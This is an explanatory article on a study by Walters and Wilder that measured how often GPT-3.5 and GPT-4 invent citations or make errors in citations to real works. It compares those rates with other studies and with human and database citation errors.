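# Errors in ChatGPT's citations of real works: the study by William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder

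## How the study collected citations and told real works from invented ones

ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, can write a short research paper with a list of references. Some of the references are to works that don't exist, and some are to real works but get a detail wrong, such as the year, the volume number or an author's name. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, measured how often each problem occurs. They had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write 84 papers, then tried to find all 636 works cited in them. GPT-3.5 was free at the time, while GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost subscribers $20 a month.

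The paper appeared in September 2023 in the journal *Scientific Reports*. Its first author, William H. Walters, then ran the library of Manhattan College in New York and works on bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations. Southern Illinois University later chose Walters as its dean of Library Affairs, as Rosenbery (2025) reports in *SIU chooses dean for Library Affairs*. Esther Isabelle Wilder is a professor of sociology at Lehman College, part of the City University of New York, and Wilder's profile there covers disability, quantitative literacy and patterns in scholarly publishing. The two have written together since 1997, including papers on how completely bibliographic databases cover a field. That experience is relevant because the study treats failure to find a work as evidence that the work does not exist, which is weak evidence unless the searcher knows where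 the databases have gaps.

Walters and Wilder use "citation" to mean an entry in the list at the end of a paper, not the short mention in the running text. Daemen University's *Reference List*, a guide for students, divides an entry into author, date, title and source. The source includes the name of the journal or book, the volume, issue and page numbers, and a web link or DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code for one published work). Each of these parts is a field. In the study's own citation, the author field holds two names, the date is 2023, and the source is *Scientific Reports*, volume 13, article 14045 (the article number replaces page numbers). The title and authors identify a work, and the volume, issue and pages show where to find it, so a citation can get the volume, issue or pages wrong and still identify a real work.

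### The 84 papers

Walters and Wilder chose 42 topics of the kind that American universities set in first-year composition courses. They include the health effects of e-cigarettes, the original purpose of Stonehenge, the effects of Brexit on the British economy, the origins of the idea of purgatory, and the merits of molten salt reactors. Most call for a broad overview of a social, political or environmental question. Walters and Wilder avoided specialised science, whereas five of the six previous studies of invented citations that they found concerned medicine.

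Walters and Wilder gave each topic to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using a new chat each time and changing only the topic in the prompt. They began the prompt with "I want you to act as an academic researcher", then asked for a paper of about 2,000 words with citations in the text and a bibliography of at least five scholarly sources, such as journal articles and scholarly books.

ChatGPT's replies had a length limit at the time, and the first reply never contained a whole paper. When the text broke off, Walters and Wilder typed "Please continue", sometimes more than once. If they did this near the end of a paper, ChatGPT sometimes added more text after the bibliography, and occasionally more references. They discarded everything after the first bibliography. They generated all the texts in the first week of April 2023.

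The papers were much shorter than requested. None exceeded 1,400 words, and the averages were 834 words for GPT-3.5 and 1,003 for GPT-4. Twelve of the 42 GPT-3.5 papers listed fewer than five works, while every GPT-4 paper listed at least five, with an average of almost ten. The sample was therefore uneven, with 222 citations from GPT-3.5 and 414 from GPT-4. Every cited work was at least broadly relevant to the paper's topic, and 93% were scholarly.

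Two features of this design limit what readers can conclude from the percentages. Each version of ChatGPT wrote only one paper per topic, so the study doesn't measure how much the citations would vary if the same prompt were run twice. Also, citations from the same reply, such as ten references on molten salt reactors, are likely to be good or bad together, so 414 citations from 42 papers are less informative than 414 citations from 414 papers would be.

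### Real or fabricated

For each citation, Walters and Wilder recorded the full bibliographic details and the type of work (article, book, chapter or website). They then searched for the work in Google, Google Scholar, Amazon, the biomedical index PubMed, the general citation database Scopus, the library catalogue WorldCat, the Directory of Open Access Journals, and the websites of publishers and journals, among other places. The range of topics called for a broad search. A book on purgatory, for example, will not be in PubMed, so anyone who searched only there would wrongly conclude that it was invented.

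Walters and Wilder counted a citation as real if they found a work that matched or nearly matched it in both title and authors. They ignored the other fields in this decision, so a citation with a matching title and authors but the wrong journal counted as a real citation with an error. They classified a citation as fabricated if they found no matching work.

Before classifying an article as fabricated, Walters and Wilder also browsed the journal volume and issue named in the citation and searched the publisher's website. They could do this for nearly all the suspect articles, because only 2% of the fabricated articles were attributed to fabricated journals.

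This last check can catch only real works that the databases missed. Walters and Wilder describe no second look at the works that had already passed as real, and databases can contain entries for works that do not exist. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) report a Google Scholar entry for a conference paper that its supposed authors never published, and a Semantic Scholar entry that lacked the last three words of its title. The risk to this study was probably small, because in April 2023 chatbots had been in wide use for only a few months and few of the works they invented can have reached the databases. Anyone who repeats the study now would do well to open each work as well as check its database record.

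A bigger uncertainty is what counts as "nearly matched", because Walters and Wilder set no threshold. Their one example, a citation that gives one author's initials to the next author on the list, clearly refers to a real work. But careful people could disagree about a citation with the right title and only one right author out of three. Walters and Wilder mention no second coder or measure of agreement. In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) had two researchers search independently and settle their differences by discussion. However, Walters and Wilder released all 84 texts and their data file, so readers can sort the citations again themselves.

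Walters and Wilder classified 55% of the GPT-3.5 citations and 18% of the GPT-4 citations as fabricated. Most of the improvement came from journal articles, where the fabricated share fell from 73% to 18%. For book chapters the share was 70% with both versions, though the GPT-3.5 papers cited only 10 chapters and the GPT-4 papers only 23.

Walters and Wilder identified 101 real citations from GPT-3.5 and 340 from GPT-4. In the second half of the study, they checked only these for substantive errors, meaning wrong information in a field of the citation rather than style errors such as stray capitals in a title. The error rate, the share of real citations with at least one substantive error, was 43% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for GPT-4.

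### Two faulty references

An example from another study shows where the line between "fabricated" and "real with errors" runs. In the same month, April 2023, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for short medical papers, and they reproduce one reply with three references. Two are invented. The third, to a paper by Telfer and co-authors, gives the right authors, title and journal, but the wrong year, volume, page numbers and PubMed number (the code that PubMed assigns to each paper). By Walters and Wilder's rule, this is a real citation with errors. A reader should be able to find the paper by searching for its title, but not by using the volume and page numbers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues likewise classify the citation as "authentic but inaccurate".

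The second, more awkward example comes from *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), posted in September 2026 ahead of a conference the following February. Denny and colleagues searched recent literature on computing education for references containing false information. They reprint one from a 2025 paper, number 56 in its list, which credits a study called "Conversing with Copilot" to Di Yang, Stuart MacNeil and Andrew Petersen and dates it 2024. The title is real, but the paper, about a programming assistant, is by Denny, Kumar and Giacaman (2022), who posted it in October 2022 and published it in conference proceedings in March 2023. Paul Denny is thus the first author of both the misattributed paper and the study that caught the misattribution. As far as Denny and colleagues could discover, the three people named in the reference have never published together.

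Under Walters and Wilder's rule, this citation counts as fabricated because its title matches a real paper but its authors do not. Yet a reader can find that paper directly from the title, and it is probably the one the citing authors needed. In that respect, the Copilot reference is no worse than the Telfer one.

There is still a case for the stricter treatment. Titles repeat, especially short and general ones, so a checker who ignores the authors' names may match a citation to an unrelated work. A reference with the wrong names also misinforms readers about who did the work, even if they can find it. A matching title is usually enough when the count is meant to show whether readers can recover the source, but a count of false statements about the literature has to include errors in the names.

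Other researchers have defined fabrication more narrowly. In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published in *The Lancet* an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) quotes their definition of fabricated references as those "whose claimed titles correspond to no existing publication". They classed a reference to a work that was in a database but had the wrong identifier attached as a "reference error". Only the title matters for fabrication under this definition, so the Copilot reference would not count as fabricated, although Walters and Wilder would call it that. The narrow definition suits an automated search through 97.1 million references, because a missing title is a fairly reliable sign of fabrication and a mismatched name often is not. But it leaves out many faulty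 citations. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, complained in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that citations which are inaccurate without being wholly invented are the "bigger and more important problem".

At the other extreme, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a test set for software that checks references, described in *CiteAudit*. They call a citation hallucinated if no authoritative record agrees with it in every essential field: title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year, and web address or identifier. They ignore missing page numbers, odd capitals, and the ordinary gap in dates between a preprint and the published version. By this definition, the Telfer reference is also a hallucination, because of its year and PubMed number. *HALLMARK* (2026), another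 such test set, includes "correct paper, wrong venue" among its 14 types of hallucination, whereas Walters and Wilder treat that case as an error in a real citation.

The standard for a match varies even within *CiteAudit*. The instructions Shi and colleagues wrote for their checking model end with a looser test, which requires the title and authors to agree but allows reasonable differences in venue and year. The Telfer reference might well pass that test. But under the same instructions, a single substituted word in the title of an academic paper means no match, whereas Walters and Wilder would accept a near match.

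Some medical researchers have tried rules in between. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* counts a reference as hallucinated if the work does not exist, or if at least two of title, first author and year are wrong. Under this rule the Copilot reference is hallucinated and the Telfer one is not, the same results that Walters and Wilder's criteria give. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* counts a reference as merely inaccurate if the checker can identify the original publication, which would presumably include the Copilot reference.

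How a study defines a bad citation can greatly change its headline figure. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports two rates for the same 300 references on neurocritical care: a "hallucination rate" of 55.0%, which counts any inaccuracy, and a "fabrication rate" of 28.3%, which counts only references to publications that don't exist. Two raters agreed on 95.3% of the references, so people can apply a written rule of this kind consistently, though their agreement does not show which rule is better.

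### Ten citations on the border

Changing the rule for what counts as fabricated would change both of Walters and Wilder's results, because every citation that leaves the fabricated group joins the real citations from which the error rate is calculated. Suppose a second checker decided that ten of GPT-4's 74 fabricated citations were, like the Copilot reference, real works under the wrong names. The number of fabricated citations would fall to 64 out of 414. The number of real citations would rise from 340 to 350, and because each of the ten has a wrong author field, the number with errors would rise from about 82 (24% of 340) to about 92. A stricter checker could instead reclassify ten real citations as fabricated.

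| GPT-4 citations | Fabricated | Real | Real with errors | Fabrication rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 74 | 340 | about 82 | 18% | 24% |
| Ten fabricated citations become real | 64 | 350 | about 92 | 15% | 26% |
| Ten faulty real citations become fabricated | 84 | 330 | about 72 | 20% | 22% |

The more forgiving checker therefore reports a lower fabrication rate and a higher error rate for the same GPT-4 citations. The rates for GPT-3.5's citations are more sensitive because there are fewer of them. Reclassifying ten from fabricated to real but containing errors would lower the fabrication rate from 55% to 50% and raise the error rate from 43% to about 48%.

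It is unclear whether ten is a realistic number, because the paper gives no count of fabricated citations with genuine titles. About 20 of GPT-4's real citations (6%) had errors in the author names, so some cases were certainly close to the line between real and fabricated. Denny and colleagues found that 17 of their 30 confirmed hallucinations combined a real title with false details, and seven of those 17 listed at least one correct author. However, they looked specifically for mismatched authors, and their references came from papers published in 2025 and 2026, so the proportion may not apply to ChatGPT's citations from April 2023.

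This re-sorting does not affect the citations that were already correct. About 58 of GPT-3.5's 222 citations (26%) pointed to a real work and had no substantive error, as did about 258 of GPT-4's 414 (62%).

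## Which parts of the citations were wrong, and how often

Besides substantive errors, Walters and Wilder counted formatting errors, which only break the rules of citation style. They also followed every web link to see whether it led to the cited work. The error rates of 43% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for GPT-4 include only substantive errors. Only citations of real works can have substantive errors, because an invented article has no true page numbers to compare with.

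Some errors are hard to classify as substantive or formatting. Walters and Wilder count a wrong publisher as a substantive error, but a missing publisher or missing page numbers as formatting errors. Yet they also write that substantive errors include omissions that might make the full text hard to find, which a missing page range could do. They don't explain how they decided such cases. The choice has little effect on the totals, because very few citations lacked either detail. If every missing publisher and page range counted as substantive, GPT-4's error rate would rise by about 2 percentage points at most, and GPT-3.5's by about 4.

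### Errors in each field

The error rates in the table below and the totals of 101 and 340 real citations come from Walters and Wilder. The smaller denominators are calculated from their figures for how many works of each type ChatGPT cited and what share of them was fabricated.

| Substantive error | Applies to | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | All real citations | 43% of 101 | 24% of 340 |
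| Author names | All real citations | 14% of 101 | 6% of 340 |
| Title of the work | All real citations | 6% of 101 | 3% of 340 |
| Date | All real citations | 22% of 101 | 16% of 340 |
| Journal title | Articles | 14% of 35 | 4% of 208 |
| Volume, issue or pages | Articles and chapters | 34% of 38 | 13% of 215 |
| Publisher or organisation | Books, chapters and websites | 9% of 66 | 3% of 132 |

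Both versions got the numbers in a citation wrong more often than the names and titles. GPT-3.5's 34% error rate for volume, issue or pages is the highest figure in the table after the overall rate, but it is also one of the least certain. It is based on 13 errors in only 38 citations, because most of the real works that GPT-3.5 cited were books, which have no volume or page range. A simple 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance variation in the sample, runs from about 19% to 49%.

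The figures for authors and titles are low partly because the matching rule classed citations with badly wrong authors or titles as fabricated, which excluded them from this table. The rule did not exclude citations with wrong years, volumes or pages in the same way.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) applied no such filter and found that authors were the worst field by a wide margin. The researchers had nine openly available language models generate 108,000 citations on computer science topics, then checked every field, even in citations to works that don't exist. When the prompt asked for 15 citations at a time, no model got the authors right in more than 14% of them. The best model got 13% of author fields and 40% of titles right, so at least two-thirds of its citations with a correct title had an error in the authors. Walters and Wilder's rule would have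 classified some of those as fabricated. These were fairly small models, and their overall accuracy is no guide to GPT-4's. But the contrast is a reason not to read the 6% in the table as the chance that ChatGPT gets the authors wrong when the title is genuine.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) prints several faulty citations beside the correct details. They come from GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, but show what such errors look like. One is to "Retrieval-augmented generation for knowledge-intensive NLP tasks", a 2020 conference paper by Patrick Lewis and others. GPT-4.1 gave the right title and first author, but ended the author list with Riedel instead of Kiela, dated the paper 2023 and placed it in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, volume 11, pages 945–963. The paper is in *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems*,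 volume 33, pages 9459–9474. In Walters and Wilder's table, this would be one faulty citation with errors in four rows: author names, date, journal title, and volume, issue or pages.

Such overlaps were also common in Walters and Wilder's study. Their percentages, converted to counts and added up, give 66 errors in GPT-3.5's 43 faulty citations and about 124 in GPT-4's 82 or so, an average of about 1.5 per faulty citation for both versions. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked newer models with web search for the details of particular papers. Sometimes a single field was wrong, and sometimes the author, title and venue were all wrong, which suggests that the model had supplied a different paper's details. Walters and Wilder could not count a complete and accurate citation to the wrong paper as an error, because their prompts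 didn't ask for particular papers.

### Formatting and links

Every citation followed the general layout of American Psychological Association (APA) style, which ChatGPT used by default. But 45% of GPT-3.5's 222 citations and 40% of GPT-4's 414, including fabricated ones, had at least one formatting error. Nearly all of these (44% of GPT-3.5's citations and 39% of GPT-4's) used capital letters throughout a title that APA style would capitalize like an ordinary sentence. GPT-3.5 also put unnecessary quotation marks in 8% of its citations and wrote out authors' first names in 4%, but GPT-4 rarely made either error.

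Walters and Wilder found the same kinds of formatting errors in real and fabricated citations, so neat formatting does not make a citation more likely to be real. They ignored ChatGPT's lack of italics and a few details that differ between recent editions of the APA manual, such as the place of publication.

Few real citations had links (5 of GPT-3.5's 101 and 27 of GPT-4's 340, calculated from the percentages). Ten of these 32 links did not lead to the cited work. GPT-3.5 included links more often in fabricated citations (18%) than in real ones (5%), so a link was not evidence that a GPT-3.5 citation was real.

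A wrong DOI could show up in the published results only as a wrong link, because APA style writes DOIs as links and the table of substantive errors has no row for DOIs. Only about 16 of the 243 real article citations had a link, too few to show how reliably ChatGPT reproduced DOIs. The study did not count a missing link as an error. If it had, more than 90% of the real article citations would have been faulty.

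### How precise the error rates are

The standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 33% to 53% for GPT-3.5's error rate and about 19% to 29% for GPT-4's. The rates differ by 19 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 8 to 30, so GPT-4's better result is unlikely to be due to chance.

This formula treats citations as independent, which is doubtful when several come from the same paper. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of citations per paper and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same paper. GPT-3.5's papers averaged about 2.4 real citations each, and GPT-4's about 8.1. Walters and Wilder don't report ρ, but if it were 0.1, GPT-4's interval would widen to about 18% to 30% and GPT-3.5's would hardly change.

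The error rate depends more on how strictly dates are judged than on sampling error. Walters and Wilder note that a common problem in citations of older works was giving the date the work was posted online instead of its original publication date. A reader can usually still find the work from such a citation, and some checkers would count it as correct.

If date errors were not counted, between 8% and 21% of GPT-4's 340 citations of real works would still be faulty. The published figures don't allow a more exact estimate. About 54 of the 82 faulty citations had a wrong date, and if none of those had any other error, 28 faulty citations would remain, or 8%. The table lists about 70 errors of other kinds, which would affect 21% of the citations if each were in a different one. This upper limit holds only if the table covers every kind of substantive error, and Walters and Wilder seem to have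 checked edition statements too, which have no row. For GPT-3.5, the same reasoning gives a range of 21% to 43%. The year may therefore have been the only error in most of GPT-4's faulty citations, or in only a few.

Among citations to real works, the error rate fell by almost half from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. As a share of all citations, however, real citations with errors stayed level, at 43 of 222 with GPT-3.5 (19%) and about 82 of 414 with GPT-4 (20%), because a much larger share of GPT-4's citations were to real works. GPT-4's bibliographies were also longer, so its average paper contained about two faulty citations to real works, against one in the average GPT-3.5 paper. With GPT-4, these faulty citations slightly outnumbered the 74 fabricated ones.

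### Why details of real works go wrong

Bhattacharyya and colleagues attributed invented citations to the fact that language models predict the next word from statistical patterns and cannot distinguish true information from false. Walters and Wilder considered this explanation incomplete, arguing that if ChatGPT relied on prediction alone, one might expect all its citations to be fabricated or otherwise wrong. They suggested that the software may identify citations and copy them exactly, and that errors arise when it fails to identify which parts of the text are bibliographic data.

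A system that only predicts the next word can reproduce a text exactly if that text appeared often enough in its training data, so the premise of this argument is weak. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* with GPT-Neo, a family of models trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They gave the models the beginnings of passages from the training data and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. Fifty tokens is about 25 words, roughly the length of a citation.

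A GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) completed 40% of the passages exactly. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on different data, completed about 6%, so most of GPT-Neo's success came from memorised text and not from good guessing. The sample deliberately included many repeated passages, so 40% is not a typical rate. But models were more likely to copy a passage exactly if it occurred more often in the training data, and larger models copied more. The experiment also made recall easier than it was for ChatGPT, because the models were given the original words leading up to each passage, whereas ChatGPT had only a topic and its own essay.

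Kalai and Vempala (2023) make a theoretical argument on the same side in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They proved, for a simplified setting, that a model whose probabilities are accurate must invent arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what somebody had for lunch. It must do so at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Publications usually appear more than once, since even an article that nobody cites will be on its authors' CVs and in several indexes. The theorem therefore does not imply that a predictive model must get citations wrong. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be to blame instead, because a model has to store much besides bibliographic details.

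None of this rules out special handling of citations in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model trained first to predict the next token and then on human feedback, but it omits other details of the training method. It mentions no separate process for citations, and ordinary prediction can explain a mixture of right and wrong citations without one.

Evidence from inside another model also fits poorly with the idea that models copy whole citations. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect citation errors from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Classifiers trained on one field of a citation scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on that field, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only between 0.46 and 0.59 on a different field. If the model either copied a citation as a unit or failed to, errors in different fields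 would probably look more alike. It is unknown whether GPT-4 works the same way.

If repetition in the training data is what matters, well-known works should have more accurate citations. Niimi tested this by asking GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 citations, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had errors, and 17 were fabricated. The number of times other publications had cited a paper, taken as a stand-in for how often it occurred in the training data, was a good predictor of accuracy. On a logarithmic scale, its correlation with the similarity between GPT-4.1's version and the true details was 0.75. (Rao and Callison-Burch likewise found newer models with web search more accurate on popular papers than on recent ones.)

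Niimi also proposes a threshold of about 1,200 citations, above which GPT-4.1 reproduced the details almost word for word. This overstates the result, because some papers with far more citations still came out wrong, including the Lewis paper, which had 12,218. The threshold comes from the least-cited paper in the near-perfect group, which had 1,248 citations.

Among the 68 partly correct citations, titles and first authors became more accurate fairly early as papers became better known. Journal names and co-authors were rarely right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers stayed unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi attributes this to people mentioning titles and lead authors in many places, such as blog posts and discussions, but seldom giving volume or page numbers outside reference lists. That explanation agrees with the order of the error rates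 in Walters and Wilder's table, though the matching rule biases the figures in the same direction. Walters and Wilder don't report citation counts for the works in their sample, so the explanation remains untested on those citations.

Niimi found no relation between a paper's fame and the accuracy of the year in its citation (a correlation of 0.04), and suggests that the model generates a year plausible for the topic instead of reproducing the true one. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, since Niimi asked for recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. All four faulty citations that Niimi prints as typical errors are dated 2023, though the papers were published between 2020 and 2022.

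Walters and Wilder accept that ChatGPT may get dates wrong because its sources disagree, since a paper can have different dates for its preprint, online version and journal issue. They doubt that messy sources also explain fabricated citations, because Google Scholar draws on similar material and doesn't invent works as often.

Haustein, Bowman and Costas (2015) found in *When is an article actually published?* that online and issue dates were on average 61 days apart at Nature Publishing Group, 84 at Wiley-Blackwell and 146 at Springer. An article posted online in November for a January issue can therefore reasonably be cited with either year. In *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies*, Mongeon, Hare and colleagues (2025) compared 5.9 million articles and reviews in two large databases, Web of Science and OpenAlex, and found different years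 for 8.1% of them. Most of these differed by one year, usually because one database recorded the online date and the other the issue date.

Disagreement on that scale could account for some of ChatGPT's wrong dates but probably not all, since 8.1% is about half of GPT-4's 16% and well under half of GPT-3.5's 22%. The comparison is rough because the database figures cover articles from 2021 to 2023, while the posting dates that Walters and Wilder noticed belonged to older works, for which the gap between online and issue dates can be decades. That gap cannot explain a wrong year for a book, though a reprint or a later edition might. Books made up 60 of GPT-3.5's 101 real citations, and the errors did not vary meaningfully between types of work. Sorting the 76 or so wrong dates into posting dates, reprint dates and years with no evident source would show how much of the problem comes from the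 sources.

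## How the rates compare with errors made by people and by other tools

People also make mistakes in reference lists, so ChatGPT's error rates of 43% and 24% are hard to judge without a human rate for comparison. Walters and Wilder don't give one, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite four earlier surveys of medical journals that found error rates between 4% and 48%.

### Errors in published reference lists

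The broadest baseline comes from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. Wager and Middleton's *Technical editing of research reports in biomedical journals* (2008) gathered 66 surveys of reference accuracy and found a median citation error rate of 38%. GPT-3.5's error rate was slightly higher, and GPT-4's was considerably lower.

Some human errors prevent readers from finding the cited work. Eichorn and Yankauer (1987), one of the surveys in the Cochrane review, found errors in 31% of 150 references from public health journals, and the checkers could not locate the cited work for about a tenth of the faulty references. Putterman and Lossos (1991), in *Author, verify your references!*, sampled a year of references from two Israeli medical journals. About a third had errors, and 8% of all the references had errors so serious that the article could not be identified.

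Walters and Wilder would probably have classed many of those unidentifiable references as fabricated and left them out of the error rate. Without them, roughly 25 of every 92 references in the Israeli journals had errors. That is 27%, close to GPT-4's 24%.

Co-authors, reviewers and copy editors also had a chance to correct the published references, whereas nobody edited ChatGPT's bibliographies. Wager and Middleton found that more intensive editing was associated with fewer reference errors. A comparison with authors' first drafts might therefore have been more favorable to ChatGPT.

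The error rate leaves out ChatGPT's worst failures, the citations it fabricated. The median error rate in the surveys was 38%, so 62% of references in a typical survey were entirely correct. GPT-4's share was also 62% when fabricated citations are counted as wrong. Nearly half of its citations that were not entirely correct (74 of 156) were to works that don't exist.

A smaller survey, *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS* (Mohta, 2008), lists the errors one by one. Mohta was able to check 106 of the 114 references in one issue of an Indian journal of paediatric surgery, leaving out textbooks. Twenty-nine had errors (27%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 36%). Most of the errors were in authors' names, especially those of co-authors, and very few were in years, volumes or pages.

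These surveys are old. Wager and Middleton's search ended in 2007, before many authors could rely on today's reference software. Santos, Peroni and Mucheroni (2023) examined 729 articles from around October 2019 in *An analysis of citing and referencing habits across all scholarly disciplines* and concluded that errors had persisted despite reference managers. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) checked papers from four computing conferences in 2021 and 2025 in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*. Misspelled, reversed, missing and extra author names were so frequent in both years that the researchers counted only the worst cases. Human errors evidently remain common, but these findings don't show whether the rate is still near 38%.

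Nakken, Aquilino and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Inaccuracies in Orthopaedic Surgery*, report a "total citation error rate" of 20.1% for 229 references in seven articles from 2024. They checked whether each cited work supported the statement it was cited for, and deliberately ignored wrong journal names, volumes and pages. Most researchers call a failure of support a quotation error, and Wager and Middleton report a separate median for such errors, 20%. Walters and Wilder did not check ChatGPT's essays for quotation errors, so neither figure can serve as a baseline for their 43% and 24%.

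Newer chatbots can have much lower error rates than any of the human baselines. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) tested chatbots on searches for medical studies. The rate of errors in details such as the year or lead author was 5.9% for Claude, 1.5% for ChatGPT and 0.2% for Gemini.

### Errors in databases and citation tools

Many people copy citations from databases, which also contain errors. Sauvayre (2022), in *Types of Errors Hiding in Google Scholar Data*, checked 281 Google Scholar records of documents listed as citing a brain-imaging study of a dead salmon. In 133 of 280 records (47.5%), the name of the journal or other source was wrong. That rate is close to GPT-3.5's 43%, but it covers only one field of each record.

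When Sauvayre counted every kind of problem, 279 of the 281 records had at least one. This count is much broader than Walters and Wilder's, since it includes duplicate records, wrong publishers, and documents that didn't cite the salmon study at all. The figures for single fields are easier to compare. Of the Google Scholar records, 19% had errors in the author field, 21% in the title and 11% in the year. Most of the year errors were missing years. GPT-4's real citations had fewer errors in authors and titles but more in dates.

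The sample was unusual, however, because more than a quarter of the records were for theses, reports, blog posts and other documents outside journals and books. These records tended to have more errors. Sauvayre collected the data in October 2017, so the results may not apply to Google Scholar today.

Google Scholar listed a nonexistent salmon article in the journal *NeuroImage*. The study was a conference poster, and the journal had printed only the conference programme, in a supplement. Anyone who copied that record would have cited a nonexistent article without using a chatbot. Walters and Wilder's rule would treat the citation as real but with the wrong journal, because the title and authors match the poster.

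Automatic citation buttons had an even higher error rate in one study, but it counted formatting faults as errors. Scheinfeld and Chung (2024), in *MEDLINE citation tool accuracy*, generated APA citations for 30 articles in both PubMed and Ovid MEDLINE, a commercial platform for searching the same medical literature. None of the 60 citations was fully correct, but all 60 lacked a hanging indent (the indent on every line after the first), which alone was enough to fail them.

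The other errors were mostly of the same kind, such as wrong capitals, missing italics and a missing "&" before the last author. Both tools gave every author's name and initials correctly, and their dates, volume numbers and DOIs were accurate. Ovid left out the issue number in 23 citations, but Walters and Wilder did not penalise that. Few if any of the 60 citations would have a substantive error by their definition.

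Curated databases also copy citations fairly reliably. Buchanan's *Accuracy of Cited References* traced more than 5,400 cited articles from chemistry journals through two databases. Between 1.2% and 6.9% failed to link to the right article. One database also corrected about half of the citing authors' own mistakes, and the other corrected about a sixth.

Researchers have no standard way to measure citation errors. Scheinfeld, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Formatting Accuracy of APA Style References*, reviewed 32 studies of formatting and found 64 different measures of accuracy. They propose "verifiability" for whether a reference's details match the original work, and "formatting accuracy" for whether they follow the style guide. Walters and Wilder's rates of 43% and 24% concern verifiability, whereas all 60 automatic citations failed almost entirely because of formatting.

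### Why another study of GPT-3.5 found 87%

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 12 April 2023, days after Walters and Wilder did. Of the 115 references in the 30 short medical papers it wrote, 61 were to real works, and 53 of those (87%) had at least one error. Walters and Wilder found half that rate for the same version of ChatGPT, and they cite the 87% figure without explaining the difference. They also write that a study by Day had very similar results, but according to their own table, only one of Day's 18 citations was to a real work.

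The most likely explanation is the PubMed number. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked ChatGPT for one with every reference and checked it along with the authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages. The PubMed number was wrong in 107 of 115 references (93%). The other eight were the only references without errors, so all 53 faulty references to real works must have had a wrong PubMed number.

Some of the 53 may have had no other error. Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't report the errors in real references separately, but their totals imply minimums. The volume was wrong in 74 (64%) of all 115 references, and only 54 references were fabricated, so at least 20 of the 61 real ones had a wrong volume. By the same reasoning, at least 20 had wrong pages and at least 15 had a wrong year.

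| GPT-3.5, real works | Bhattacharyya and colleagues (estimated minimum) | Walters and Wilder |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 33% | 34% (volume, issue or pages) |
| Pages | 33% | 34% (volume, issue or pages) |
| Year | 25% | 22% |

The minimums are the true values if the researchers marked every field of a fabricated reference as wrong, and their average of 4.3 wrong fields per reference fits that assumption. If so, the two studies roughly agree on the fields they share, and the PubMed number accounts for much of the gap. This is still an inference, and the error rate without the PubMed number could be anywhere from 33% to 87%.

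Apart from the PubMed number, the list of fields Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked was no stricter than that of Walters and Wilder, who also checked issue numbers and publishers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest only that accuracy might have been better if they had not asked for PubMed numbers, but they did not run the prompts without that request.

The effect of medical topics is also conjecture, because neither study compared medical and general topics using the same prompt. Walters and Wilder's broad topics may have led ChatGPT to cite better-known works, whose details it was more likely to have memorised. Within medicine, five specialties had no fully correct references and infectious disease had the highest share, at 22%, but each specialty had only 9 to 14 references.

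The type of work cited probably explains little of the difference between the two studies' error rates. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked for papers indexed in Medline, whereas the real citations from GPT-3.5 in Walters and Wilder's study were mostly to books. But Walters and Wilder found similar error rates for books and articles.

### Numeric errors as a sign of AI use

Walters and Wilder suggest that instructors can look at citations to detect essays written by ChatGPT. They call its citation errors "distinctive", especially the numeric ones, but don't compare them with human errors. Mohta's list allows a rough comparison.

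| Share of all errors found | Mohta, human authors (44 errors) | GPT-3.5 (66 errors) | GPT-4 (about 124 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author names | 77% | 21% | 16% |
| Year, volume, issue or pages | 14% | 53% | 66% |
| Title, journal or publisher | 9% | 26% | 18% |

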